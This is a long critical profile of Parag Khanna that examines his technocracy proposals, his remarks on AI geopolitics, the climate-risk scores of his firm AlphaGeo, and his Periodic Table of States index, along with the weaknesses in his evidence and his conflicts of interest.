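### The argument of Technocracy in America

*Technocracy in America: Rise of the Info-State* appeared in January 2017, shortly before Donald Trump's first inauguration. Khanna had written it as the last part of *Connectography* but cut it for length. In an interview on his website, he said he had changed barely a word after Trump's victory because the book was about institutions, not particular people.

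Khanna's argument for technocracy starts from the premise that democracy is a means to good government and has to be judged by its results. He told Geopolitical Monitor that Americans confuse "input legitimacy", which comes from how citizens choose a government, with "output legitimacy", which comes from what the government delivers. He listed things he thinks citizens everywhere want, including safe streets, clean water, good schools and freedom of expression. Most people probably do want all of these, but they disagree about which to give up when they can't have everything. Singapore, one of his models, restricts freedom of expression more than most democracies would accept.

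His second premise is that the United States has too much representation and too little administration. He says Congress is full of lawyers who argue, while governors and mayors, who actually run things, have too little power. Each change of president removes thousands of senior officials, and getting the system working again can take months or years. In The Cipher Brief's *Fix What is Broken*, he said that budget cuts since the Reagan years had also weakened the civil service. He cites America's falling rankings in life expectancy, education and public safety as evidence of the results.

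He then argues that other countries have already solved many of these problems. He takes direct democracy from Switzerland. Esoteric Revue's *Technocracy in America* (2018), a blog review that quotes the book at length, reports that Switzerland has held more than half of the world's national referendums since 1848, and that 100,000 signatures are enough to propose a constitutional amendment. He also admires the Swiss Federal Council, in which seven ministers from several parties govern jointly. He takes three practices from Singapore: a well-paid civil service chosen on merit, "foresight officers" in every ministry who prepare scenarios for ministers, and numerical targets that officials check regularly.

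Khanna uses the term "direct technocracy" for a system in which experts lead and constantly consult the public through votes, surveys and data. In an essay for *The Straits Times*, republished on the website of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2017), he presented it as a middle path between populism, which can be reckless with money and divide a society, and rule by authoritarian experts, who can be "tone-deaf" and provoke resentment.

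| Institution | Khanna's proposal |
|---|---|
| Presidency | The winner of the popular vote governs with a committee of experienced administrators |
| House of Representatives | A parliament of several parties, whose coalitions can fall between elections |
| Senate | An Assembly of Governors; each state elects two, and one of them works in Washington |
| Supreme Court | Ten-year terms, nomination by a panel of experts, and a duty to propose constitutional amendments |
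| Civil service | Better pay, longer careers and fewer political appointees in charge |

Accounts of Khanna's proposed presidency differ somewhat. In *Technocracy in America*, he proposes seven members. He told The Cipher Brief that an elected president would sit with "a half dozen, or a dozen" others, while Esoteric Revue describes an executive that members of parliament choose from among themselves. The method of selection matters because a parliament can normally dismiss an executive it has chosen, whereas a president with a separate popular mandate is much harder to remove.

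### Problems with the evidence

Khanna chose his models from the countries that score best. In HuffPost's *Sick Of American Democracy?* he wrote that every country ranked above America on one index of democratic quality had a multi-party parliamentary system. Plenty of badly governed countries have one too, so the comparison can't show that the system caused the success. Some of his models also benefit from being small and rich. When The Cipher Brief raised the issue of size, Khanna replied that governments can pick individual practices without adopting a whole foreign system. That would work for a practice such as scenario planning, but a seven-member executive may depend on the Swiss habit of sharing power among parties.

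He also told Geopolitical Monitor that, according to the World Values Survey, the share of Europeans and Americans who think it essential to live in a democracy had fallen from two-thirds to under one-third since the Second World War. The survey began only in 1981, and his figures seem to come from a comparison of older and younger people, which doesn't show what people thought in 1945.

Swissinfo's *A critic who misunderstands Swiss democracy* found a plain error in Khanna's account of Switzerland, one of his two main models. Khanna wrote that Swiss campaigners had recently launched an initiative to abolish parliament, but the Swiss Federal Chancellery said there had been no such initiative. He may have meant a proposal to fill one chamber by lottery.

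The article's larger objection is to Khanna's proposal that governments learn what people think from social media and other data sources as well as from ballots. Swissinfo asks what his experts would do if opinion on Facebook turned against immigration, and whether they would have to obey it. A Swiss referendum gives a binding yes or no, but someone has to interpret social media comments, and in Khanna's system that would be the experts whose policy is in question.

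### Who removes an expert who is wrong?

If specialists at a national health agency adopted a bad policy and refused to change it, Khanna's design would make it easy to hold the politicians above them accountable. Voters can replace governors, and he wrote in HuffPost that a parliamentary coalition that breaks its promises risks losing power within 90 days. Supreme Court justices would leave after ten years regardless of their record.

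Khanna wants specialists to be harder for politicians to control. He says a technocrat "doesn't just serve at the pleasure of the president", and he wants civil servants to carry long-term plans from one administration to the next. This protects competent officials from vindictive politicians, but it also protects officials who are wrong.

The Cipher Brief asked Khanna how he would stop a technocratic elite from becoming a corrupt oligarchy. He answered that democracy doesn't guarantee protection against tyranny either, and cited Plato's view that it produces tyranny unless "guardians" moderate it. His guardians "would not be lifelong leaders", he said, and voters might elect them. He also said there must be "some set of mechanisms" to stop anyone hijacking the long-term national interest. He didn't say what the mechanisms were, and the danger he described was of the public or a demagogue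 overruling the experts, not of the experts becoming corrupt, which he had been asked about.

Khanna's other writing offers three ways to find or reverse officials' mistakes, but none gives anyone the job of dismissing the official responsible. Regular targets would reveal some failures, provided that the people who set them are not the people they measure. Referendums could overturn a policy. He also calls devolution "as powerful a check on tyranny as democracy", because states can try different policies and citizens can compare the results.

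An executive committee may make it harder to hold leaders accountable. A Kirkus review that Khanna reprints on his website praises the book but notes that he says seven heads are better than one without discussing Alexander Hamilton's case for a single executive. One of Hamilton's arguments was that when several people share a decision, each can blame the others and the public can't tell whom to punish. Switzerland is also an awkward model, since its parliament elects the seven ministers but can't dismiss them during their four-year term. The Swiss mostly correct policies by referendum rather than by replacing ministers. That seems to work in Switzerland, where votes are frequent and binding, and it is a good reason not to replace ballots with data.

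Khanna restated his case for technocracy during the pandemic. In *The Pandemic Proves Only Technocrats Can Save Us*, he argued that expertise was essential to preventing catastrophe, and in *The New ‘End of History’*, that "Asian democratic technocracy" had emerged as the victorious political system. Singapore did keep deaths very low, but its planners missed a risk to migrant workers, who could not vote. In 2020 the virus spread through the crowded dormitories where many of these workers live, and infected close to half of the residents by the end of the year.

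In the interview on his website, Khanna said, "Almost none of the structural reforms I argue for are going to happen". He hoped instead that the US government would copy particular policies from other countries, such as their ways of financing infrastructure.

### The technocratic republican empire

In 2025 Khanna told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was writing an essay about a "technocratic republican empire". He meant each word literally. The technocracy was the kind he had defended in 2017, he assumed that everyone was content with a republic, and he called empire a "de facto condition" of the United States, whose global role could take better or worse forms. He said that America had managed to be both a democracy and an empire during a "sweet spot period", but that this was difficult to sustain. He thought the kind of state it was becoming was now an open question.

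In the practical part of the talk, Khanna discussed parastatal organisations, which are public bodies that operate at some distance from elected politicians, such as central banks. He suggested that infrastructure, health care or a national investment fund could work the same way, with independent managers and oversight from parliament. This comes closer to answering the question about removal, because an overseer could have the power to sack a manager. He also said that such projects don't need a mandate from Congress and that a president could simply adopt a ten-year vision. But the next president could drop it, which is the kind of disruption that Khanna's civil service was supposed to prevent.

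### Artificial intelligence

Khanna's recent remarks on artificial intelligence (AI) are mostly about which countries will gain from it. In an India Today interview, *India proves that AI domination will not be a US versus China*, he argued that the spread of AI is weakening the supposed duopoly of the United States and China. The interview followed the AI Summit, apparently the one in New Delhi in February 2026. He offered India's digital public infrastructure as a third model. The term means shared, state-sponsored systems that private firms can build on, such as India's national digital identity and instant-payments network. Khanna thinks these systems' low cost and trusted reputation will appeal to governments wary of both American corporations and the Chinese state.

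This is another application of the geopolitical marketplace idea, with India as another seller. It is a good argument about using AI, since a country with digital identities and payments can deliver new services to its citizens cheaply, but it is less informative about making AI. In late 2026 the strongest models still come from American companies and the best freely downloadable ones from China, so a government that buys the Indian system may well end up running an American or Chinese model on it.

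He told the Council in 2025 that America would gain if its government and technology companies worked together. He had just attended the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings together Washington politicians and Silicon Valley executives, and was impressed by its energy. He said that the state, the army and private firms in China all work toward the same goals, whereas American technology companies had behaved like "stateless superpowers". He welcomed the prospect of joint work on AI, computing, energy and critical minerals, but disagreed with the forum's treatment of China as the "bogeyman".

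A joint effort could build power stations and mineral plants faster. But Khanna complained in 2016 that Congress listened to corporate special interests instead of citizens, and a close alliance with the technology industry could make that worse. Morozov's question about O'Reilly applies here too. Someone has to decide the joint effort's goals, and the companies have a financial interest in that decision.

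Announcements of Khanna's other appearances in 2026 mainly give themes. Synapse's *Welcome to the new Middle Ages* (2026) announced a February session on a multipolar world with AI, in which he appeared with a strategist from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The organisers promised that geography would have "the last laugh". By contrast, YPO's *The New World Investment Map* (2026) describes a private session in April that would explain how AI is "decoupling growth from physical geography". Both phrases come from the hosts and may not be his. The two ideas could fit together, since software moves easily while data centres need land, power and water. *About Parag Khanna*, on his website, lists a November 2026 talk called "Geopolitics, Geoeconomics, Geotechnology", which still uses his older vocabulary.

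He wrote most directly about the dangers of AI in the 2013 essay with Goodman, a security specialist. Goodman and Khanna warned that attackers could exploit the software in self-driving cars to cripple a city's transport, and that armed robots might fight one another with little time for a human to intervene. They also blamed an AI-based trading algorithm for the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. American regulators had traced the crash to a large automated sell order, placed in an already nervous market by a program that followed a fairly simple rule. Goodman and Khanna treated these dangers mainly as national security problems, and concluded that whoever uses AI better than its rivals will have an "undeniable strategic advantage". The sources consulted contain no statement by Khanna on AI safety, alignment, extinction risk or regulation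 beyond that essay.

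## FutureMap, AlphaGeo and his current role

For much of his time as an author, Khanna has also run companies that sell his kind of analysis to governments and investors. Hybrid Reality and FutureMap sold advice, while AlphaGeo, which he founded in 2022, sells data, including scores for how dangerous the climate will make a given place. His team there also ranks nearly 200 countries by stability. Scores should be easier to check than an essay on world order, provided the company publishes enough about how they are calculated.

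### Hybrid Reality, Factotum and FutureMap

Khanna's consulting business kept the name Hybrid Reality for several years after the 2012 book. In 2017, The Cipher Brief listed him as managing partner of Hybrid Reality, a "boutique geostrategic advisory firm", and as co-founder and chief executive of Factotum, a "leading content branding agency". Such agencies usually produce articles, videos and events that promote a client without looking like advertising. His biographies from those years use the same phrase for Factotum but list no clients.

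Startup Societies Foundation's *Paraj Khanna*, which misspells his name, dates the launch of FutureMap to 2019. Older biographies mostly fit that date. The Milken Institute's biography for a spring 2019 conference still lists Hybrid Reality and Factotum, while a later Milken biography from that year lists FutureMap instead.

FutureMap may have started earlier, but the evidence is weak. A profile from NewCities, an urban policy organisation, calls Khanna managing partner of FutureMap and is dated April 2017, but it mentions a book from 2021, so the text must have been changed later. Premium Speakers lists FutureMap beside his job at the Lee Kuan Yew School, which ended in December 2018, but it also offers talks on the post-pandemic world, so it may mix old and new text. FutureMap was probably Hybrid Reality's successor, since Khanna had the same title at both and stopped using the Hybrid Reality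 name as he began using FutureMap.

FutureMap sold advice based on scenarios, like those Khanna had worked on at the World Economic Forum. IPBES's *Scenario Planning*, a guide from the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, describes the usual steps. Workshop participants identify current trends and the main uncertainties, and build scenarios from the ways these might interact. They then look for a strategy that works reasonably well in all of them. For example, a port deciding whether to build a new terminal might consider three futures: trade keeps growing, tariffs halve it, or a new railway takes the cargo. A smaller terminal with room to expand could be the best choice even if it isn't ideal in any of them.

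FutureMap's company profile also lists techniques such as agent-based models, which simulate many people or firms each following their own rules, and red teaming, in which a group plays the opponent to find a plan's weaknesses. Clients also got custom animated maps. According to ZoomInfo's business directory, the firm advised governments on trade policy, infrastructure, attracting investment and planning "smart cities". For companies, it assessed political risk, regulation and possible partners in new markets.

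Neither description names a client. An older biography on Parag Khanna's website lists 30 governments to which he "has provided expertise", from the United States to Bhutan, but this expertise could mean a long contract or a single briefing. He told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 that a small state can adopt by dinner an idea he proposed that morning. When a State Department official asked which countries he meant, he said he had done such work in "twenty, thirty, forty countries" but described no particular project. Khanna judges a forecast by whether it played out, but that test is also hard to apply to this work, because a good set of scenarios is supposed to include futures that never happen. The work has to be judged by the client's decision, which outsiders rarely see.

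It is unclear whether FutureMap still operates. In 2023 the Milken Institute listed Khanna as head of both FutureMap and Climate Alpha, the company that became AlphaGeo. SEMI's 2025 biography and the short biography on his website in November 2026 both omit FutureMap. Startup Societies Foundation still calls him FutureMap's managing partner, but its text may be old. He has evidently stopped presenting FutureMap as his main business, but he may not have closed it.

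### From Climate Alpha to AlphaGeo

Khanna founded Climate Alpha the year after he published *MOVE*, his forecast of where people will go as the climate changes. "Alpha" is investors' slang for returns above the market's. The company raised its first outside money in 2022 and renamed itself AlphaGeo in April 2024. According to Dike (2026), in *AlphaGeo Global Pte. Ltd*, the company is based in Singapore and changed its name to reflect the expansion of its data beyond climate to economics, population and markets.

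GRESB's *AlphaGeo*, an entry in a directory of suppliers to property and infrastructure investors, lists customers including the investment firms EQT and Oaktree and the data-centre operator Khazna. The company appears to have written the entry itself. Investors can use AlphaGeo's data to check a building before buying it, or to search for places that meet their criteria. AlphaGeo has also offered stock-market indices of companies it considers resilient to climate change, and a tracker of new US factories.

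When it changed its name, AlphaGeo (2024) advertised more than 50 billion data points. It also listed nearly 100 features, 40 million locations, three climate scenarios and four time periods, which multiply to about 48 billion. If AlphaGeo counted that way, most of the data points are model estimates of the same features under different assumptions, and the total reflects the product's coverage more than the amount of observed data.

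### How the climate scores work

AlphaGeo's Climate Risk and Resilience Index gives each location two scores from 0 to 100, where a higher number means more danger.

1. The Physical Risk Score measures exposure to hazards such as floods, heat, drought, wildfire and hurricane winds. Each hazard has its own indicators. Living Geography (2025), a geography teacher's blog, lists some of them. For coastal flooding they include the depth of water in a once-in-a-century flood, and for wildfire the longest run of dry days and the amount of burnable material within two kilometres.
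2. AlphaGeo then looks for protection already in place, such as sea walls, flood barriers, water storage, desalination plants and fire detection.
3. It lowers the first score to allow for this protection. The result is the Resilience-Adjusted Risk Score.
4. Subtracting the second score from the first gives what the company calls the Adaptation Delta, or the amount of risk that the protection has removed.

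Khanna (2026), in *Resilience is not a feeling. It is a score*, gives the example of a place whose risk score falls from 90 to 35. AlphaGeo also expresses this 55-point gap as a share of the original risk, about 61%, which it calls the adaptation rate. Khanna considers such a place a better investment than one where the two scores are the same, meaning that nothing has reduced the risk.

AlphaGeo uses artificial intelligence in two ways, according to its 2024 announcement. Climate models usually divide the world into squares many kilometres wide, and machine learning helps to estimate conditions at a particular spot within a square, a process called downscaling. It also helps to find the sea walls, levees and other works. AlphaGeo then calculates the rest from the two scores by subtraction and division.

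In 2026 AlphaGeo applied the index to 72 of the world's largest cities. The table shows Khanna's example alongside some of the results in Gizmodo's *The World’s Biggest Cities Ranked by Climate Resilience*.

| Place | Physical risk | Resilience-adjusted risk | Gap | Adaptation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna's example | 90 | 35 | 55 | 61.1% |
| Ahmedabad | 62 | 41 | 21 | 33.9% |
| Dhaka | 60 | 36 | 24 | 40% |
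| Multan | 46 | 38 | 8 | 17.4% |
| Chittagong | 46 | 30 | 16 | 34.8% |
| Ankara | 19 | 11 | 8 | 42.1% |
| Chicago | 12 | 8 | 4 | 33.3% |

Khanna's example shows a much larger drop than any of the 18 cities that Gizmodo lists. Ankara has the highest adaptation rate among them, and at that rate a score of 90 would fall only to about 52.

The gap can also mislead an investor who looks at it alone, because Dhaka's gap is six times Chicago's but Dhaka remains far more dangerous. Cohen (2026) reports in *Is Your City Prepared for Climate Disaster?* that Khanna told the *New York Times* that "resilience equals risk minus adaptation". Taken literally, his formula gives the risk that remains after adaptation, so a lower result means a more resilient city.

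Adaptation affects the ranking less than the company's pitch suggests. Gizmodo's nine most resilient cities have physical risk scores between 12 and 20, and its nine least resilient have scores between 43 and 62, but their average adaptation rates are about 32% and 28%. An ordinary hazard map would have separated the two groups. Adjusting for adaptation is more useful for comparing places that face similar danger. Multan and Chittagong have the same physical risk score, as do Lahore and Karachi, but AlphaGeo's adaptation estimates put Chittagong eight points ahead of Multan.

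Chicago ranked first of all 72. Long before he founded the company behind the index, Khanna had picked neighbouring Michigan as the place to live in 2050. That doesn't make Chicago's score suspect, since the city is far from the sea and from most hurricanes, but his agreement with his own company's index isn't independent confirmation.

### Outside evidence for the scores

There seems to be no published outside test of AlphaGeo's scores. Other research supports the premise behind them, but that doesn't show the scores are accurate. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *From climate hazard to asset value* found that protective measures can significantly change an infrastructure asset's value. *Resilience-Adjusted Credit Risk* (2026), from CISL at Cambridge, deals with how banks could account for adaptation when they lend.

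A proper test would use scores that AlphaGeo issued before a disaster. If a severe flood hit two places with the same physical score, the one with the larger gap should suffer less damage. Researchers would have to repeat this for many floods, because the damage in any single flood depends a lot on chance. They would also need to know whether each point on the scale represents the same amount of expected damage, because otherwise a 40% lower score can't be read as 40% less damage.

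The condition of protective infrastructure is another difficulty. Khanna writes that water systems failed in cities from Chennai to Monterrey after decades of deferred maintenance. AlphaGeo's announcements describe locating sea walls and treatment plants but don't explain how the company judges whether they still work. AlphaGeo also acknowledges that city averages can hide differences in risk from street to street.

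### The Periodic Table of States

Khanna and his team at AlphaGeo spent about a year on the Periodic Table of States, which is laid out like the periodic table of elements. Its first results came out in late 2024. Foreign Policy's *The Periodic Table of States* describes it as a meta-index, which combines other measurements and indices. According to GZERO Media (2025), he meant it for investors, academics and even "digital nomads" choosing where to live.

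The table uses 26 variables in two groups. Strength covers a country's size and resources, such as population, territory, industry and military power. Stateness covers how well the state works, including its public services, rule of law, infrastructure, income levels and food security. Stability is the sum of the two scores.

Switzerland ranked first, followed by Germany, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. In *How do you rank countries?*, Bardsley (2025) reports that China ranked 13th and the United Arab Emirates 27th, ahead of New Zealand at 29th and Iceland at 50th.

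Khanna aimed partly to improve on sovereign credit ratings, which assess whether a government will repay its debts but which investors often treat as a judgement on the whole country. He also thought political scientists had neglected stateness by confusing it with democracy or strength. Some had already measured it, though. Our World in Data's *Stateness Index* (2026) page presents scores from Germany's Bertelsmann foundation that go back to 2005. The scores cover whether the state controls the use of force, whether citizens accept it as legitimate and whether it provides basic services.

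Bertelsmann's definition of stateness is narrower and in one way clearer. Khanna's version includes median income and food security, which depend on a country's wealth as well as on its government. An oil exporter with mediocre officials could score higher when oil prices rise.

Adding the scores causes a bigger problem, because a high score for strength can offset poor government. Suppose one country scores 90 for strength and 40 for stateness, and another scores 65 for each. Both total 130, but a large army doesn't obviously make up for courts and hospitals that don't work. Khanna chose addition so that readers could follow the method. He acknowledged that small countries lose points for their size, which they can't control, and took Switzerland's first place as a sign of how well it is run. That conclusion is reasonable, but it comes from the stateness score, and adding size makes it harder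 to see.

The economist Frederic Schneider told Bardsley that a single figure is a poor guide for policy, even when it combines many measurements, because an education minister and a defence minister have different goals. He preferred to keep the indicators separate. Francis Fukuyama, who has written about state capacity for decades, discussed the index with Khanna in *How To Measure State Capacity*, a Persuasion podcast episode.

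### Questions at the Council on Foreign Relations

Khanna presented the table at the Council in Washington on 1 May 2025, three months into Donald Trump's second term. Ali Rogin of PBS NewsHour asked how quickly America's stateness rating might change as the administration cut back what government does. Khanna conceded that annual data arrive late, just as people notice a recession before anyone announces it. He said readers could already infer the direction from measures such as press freedom. He said America's size and military strength were holding up its rank, while it did poorly against its peers on inequality and public services.

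However, he refused to lower the American score by judgement, because he wanted to "let the data do the talking". He complained about indices in which academics set a country's score "because they say so". But one of his own sources, the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, draws heavily on surveys and expert assessments. His index therefore also includes opinion, though it enters later and is averaged over more people.

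His example of Germany has a similar weakness. He said people had doubted its second place until an election and a trillion-euro spending plan made it look like Europe's anchor again. But good headlines can't confirm a country's score if bad headlines shouldn't lower it.

Another questioner, from the Meridian International Center, objected that a national score is only an average and that places such as California and Istanbul were increasingly acting independently. Khanna agreed "1,000 percent" and said he would redo the index for cities and regions if the data existed. AlphaGeo can estimate floods and heat at a single address, but few countries publish city-level figures on the rule of law or public services.

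A State Department official pointed out that Germany, Japan and South Korea all host American troops, so some of their stability may come from the United States. Khanna didn't fully answer this. He replied that the three countries had built their own economies and were not vassals, and he offered to work out the American contribution at some point. As it stands, the table credits each country with stability that may depend on an ally, which is a weakness in an index that investors might use to judge what happens if the ally leaves.

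No one can yet check whether high scorers stay stable. Khanna said the series would have to start in 2024 because some of the data were too new to go back further. His example was the energy trilemma index, which he dated to 2023, but the World Energy Council has published an index of that name since about 2010. If he meant that one, he could reconstruct at least part of the series' earlier history and compare it with later coups, defaults and wars.

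### His position in late 2026

Parag Khanna is the founder and chief executive of AlphaGeo, according to his website as of November 2026. He also has two research fellowships. The better documented one is at the LSE's Data Science Institute, where he is a Visiting Senior Fellow from September 2025 to August 2027, according to LSE's *AlphaGeo partnership will harness data science to power sustainability research* (2025). He gives talks there and works with students and staff.

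The appointment came with a partnership between AlphaGeo, the institute and the LSE's Global School of Sustainability. LSE researchers can use the company's data and tools, for example to study how rising temperatures affect buildings or to help farmers in poorer countries plan for climate risks. The announcement's examples don't include testing the scores, but researchers with that access would be well placed to do so.

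The other fellowship is at ADIA Lab, a data-science institute in Abu Dhabi supported by the emirate's sovereign wealth fund. The SEMI biography lists him as a Visiting Research Fellow there for 2025–26. ADIA Lab's page on him confirms his AlphaGeo title but doesn't mention the fellowship. He spoke at an ADIA Lab event on 26 October 2026, so he evidently still had a connection with it.

The SEMI biography, which dates from 2025, also lists these positions:

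- member of the UAE economy ministry's International Advisory Council
- senior adviser to Gulf Capital, an investment firm in Abu Dhabi
- director of the Out of Eden Walk, a journalist's long walk along the routes of early human migration
- advisory board member at Henley & Partners, which helps wealthy people obtain residence and citizenship abroad
- trustee of the New Cities Foundation

Several of these overlap with what he measures or forecasts. He advises the UAE government and ranks it, and Bardsley reports that Khanna had recently met its officials to discuss where the country could improve. Henley & Partners earns money when rich people move, and Khanna predicts in *MOVE* that more of them will. Nothing suggests that either tie changed a score or a forecast. Credit-rating agencies face a similar conflict when they charge the borrowers they rate, and regulators generally require them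 to disclose and manage it.

His talks that autumn covered climate and geopolitics. In October he spoke at the LSE about AI and climate resilience, and gave a talk for Principles for Responsible Investment, a network of investors, on where sustainable growth will emerge. He discussed Asia and globalisation with the accounting firm KPMG on the same day as the ADIA Lab event. On 9 November he returned to the Robert Bosch Academy, where he had been a fellow, for a discussion of global governance called "The World at War".
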